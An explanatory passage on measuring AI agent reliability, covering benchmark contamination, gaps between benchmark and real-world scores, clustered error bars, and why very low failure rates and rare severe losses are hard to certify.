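Public benchmark items can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to giving a student the questions before an exam. It concludes that scores reflect both memorised answers and real ability, and recommends using secret test items and reworded questions.

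The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to offer tests of this kind. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text.

The company has an advantage here, because a ticket that arrived this week cannot be in the training data of a model released last month. Old tickets are less safe to test on if the vendor trains on customer data or if staff have used them as examples in the agent's prompt.

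### Benchmark scores and performance in use

An agent can also do worse in use than on a benchmark without having memorised anything. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering tasks with some visible example cases and scores them on hidden cases. The three strongest models tested this way would have scored 64 if graded on the visible cases, but they scored 48 on the hidden ones. Agents predicted a gap of only 5.5 points.

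The size of the gap depended on how the hidden cases differed from the visible ones. In five of the nine tasks whose visible and hidden cases came from the same source, the visible score was at most 3.1 points higher than the hidden score. Two other tasks required solutions that would work on new machines or in new regions, and on these the agents predicted hidden scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33. This is strong evidence that exchangeability matters in practice, although some tasks with same-source cases still had a gap.

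People who use an agent's work may also apply a stricter standard than the benchmark does. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) reports that David Rein had software maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes. The share they would accept was about 24 percentage points below the automated SWE-bench score. The automated results were not necessarily wrong, since maintainers may reject working code for its style or because it is hard to maintain. But the maintainers' figure is the better measure of how much AI-written code a project will accept.

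A score also measures the whole agent, including the software around the model. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks drawn from companies' real requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in one programming tool and 53.5 in another, and scores by field ranged from 30.0 for human resources to 62.0 for technology research. The best score, 64.4, may only mean that the tasks are hard, though *AlphaEval* presents it as evidence of a gap between research and production. The 11-point difference between tools is more useful to the company, because it shows that a model's published score may be a poor guide to how well an agent built on that model performs.

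### Error bars for benchmark scores

The right error bar depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their difference in generalized accuracy is within the margin of error.

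Agents A and B from the discussion of voting both succeed on 70% of runs. On a fixed set of 100 items, agent B succeeds on the same items every time, so one run measures its accuracy on those items without error. Agent A can succeed or fail on any item, so its score varies between runs, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

For generalized accuracy, the choice of items adds uncertainty. If $p_t$ is the success rate on item t, then an average over n randomly chosen items with K runs each has variance

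$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_t)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_t(1-p_t)\right]}{K}\right].$$

With one run per item, both agents have a standard error of 4.6 points. With ten, agent A's falls to 1.4 points but agent B's stays at 4.6, because repeating an item that agent B always fails adds no information. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent cases would give 1.4 points for both, about a third of the correct value for agent B. Miller therefore recommends averaging the runs on each item and computing the standard error from these averages. He also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can turn an agent like A into one like B.

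Items that share a source need a further correction. As with correlated runs of an agent, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where m is now the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between their results. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was about three times the naive one.

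*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so the design effect was about 7.7 and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

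The effect was weaker on SWE-bench, where tasks from the same software project have less in common. Forty tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random.

The usual correction estimates the correlation from the benchmark results themselves, which works badly with few sources. Resampling whole sources, for example, gave intervals with 85% coverage for the ten templates, 53% for two software projects and 0% for one, because the variation between sources can't be estimated from one source. Qiu got coverage close to 95% by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other items or agents. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on a normal approximation are unreliable for small samples even with the clustering correction, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. The company can avoid this problem by drawing one ticket at random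 from each source and using the exact binomial bound. The result then applies to an average in which each source counts equally, which differs from the average over tickets if some sources produce many more tickets than others.

### Very low failure rates

Neither method can certify very high reliability with 100 labels. If an agent makes no mistakes on $n$ independent cases, the 95% lower bound reaches a target $r$ only when $r^n\le 0.05$. This requires 299 cases for a target of 99%, as mentioned earlier, 2,995 for 99.9%, and 29,956 for 99.99%.

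The agent must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of answering 299 cases without an error, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance.

At these levels, label errors matter as much as the agent's errors. If 1% of the answer keys mark a right answer as wrong, an agent that is always right has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 cases.

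Engineers reached similar conclusions about critical software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a good estimate would need more than one failure.

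Their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Support agents seem to fit the exception because the company can run thousands of copies at once, but to certify a failure rate of one in a million, staff would have to check about three million tickets. At two minutes each, this would take 100,000 hours.

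Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a long run without failures should lead us to expect. For someone with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after $t_0$ hours without a failure, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is therefore one half. By the same formula, an agent that has answered 299 tickets correctly has about a 6% chance of answering the next 5,000 without an error. This is compatible with the 99% certificate, because an agent that is right 99% of the time would make about 50 errors on 5,000 tickets.

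Stronger conclusions need evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's track record, mathematical proofs, and combining several separately written programs. Each can help, but they concluded that even all three together fell far short of the most demanding requirements. For example, separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as different language models do.

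Littlewood and Strigini (2011) answered several responses to their article 18 years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Others defend existing rules by arguing that regulators should certify aircraft software without a demonstration of such low failure rates, since nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini reply that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, an honest assessment should make this clear. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

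They accept that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but add that the main doubt is then whether the test can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. The same is true of agents. A judge model can mark three million replies, but even with corrected scores, the company's own labels limit what the company can certify.

Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on dangerous cases because random tests rarely produce the conditions that matter most. Suppose a serious loss is possible only on requests for large refunds, which make up 1% of tickets. If the agent correctly handles 299 randomly chosen large-refund requests, the company can certify that it fails on at most 1% of such requests, so at most 0.01% of all tickets lead to a serious loss. Certifying the same 0.01% limit with tickets drawn at random from the whole stream would take nearly 30,000 tickets. The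 0.01% limit is valid only if the agent cannot cause a serious loss on other tickets, which the company can ensure by blocking large payments on them.

### How bad the failures are

A success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose two agents each make 100 mistakes on 10,000 tickets. One agent's mistakes cost the company €10 each, or €1,000 in total. The other agent makes 99 mistakes that cost €10 each and once accidentally pays a customer €50,000, so its mistakes cost €50,990. Both have a 99% success rate. A test of 299 tickets has only a 3% chance of including the €50,000 mistake, which happens once in 10,000 tickets.

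Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. In that case, a small sample probably misses the worst failures, so its average severity is likely to be far too low.

Rabanser and colleagues use the same product for their safety score, but leave that score out of their overall reliability score. They argue that averaging it in would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But the safety score is itself an average. It weights minor violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1, so four minor violations count as much as one severe one, however much damage the severe one does.

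No sample of losses can give a useful upper bound on the average loss unless something limits the largest possible loss. The company can set such a limit by blocking any payment above, say, €500. If the agent makes at most one payment per ticket and the company has certified a failure rate of at most 1%, the average amount wrongly paid per ticket is at most €5. The limit doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a leaked customer file.

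### Official guidance

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level. It also warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

For language models, official guidance is newer and less settled. In its statistical report, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are measuring and what they assume. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a separate draft about running benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to that draft, presents findings on agent reliability that the researchers consider directly relevant to it.

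The fullest recent guidance comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to:

- define what they want to measure before they start;
- use a power analysis, which calculates the chance that a test of a given size will detect a real difference, to assess whether a benchmark has enough items;
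- consider contamination, and keep questions or answers private where possible;
- check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

The last recommendation is similar to the company's practice of having staff check a random sample of its judge's verdicts. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that the results hold in real conditions. A benchmark score alone cannot demonstrate this, but a random sample of live tickets comes from those conditions. The network's guidance does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to NIST's draft and Rabanser and colleagues, among other sources.
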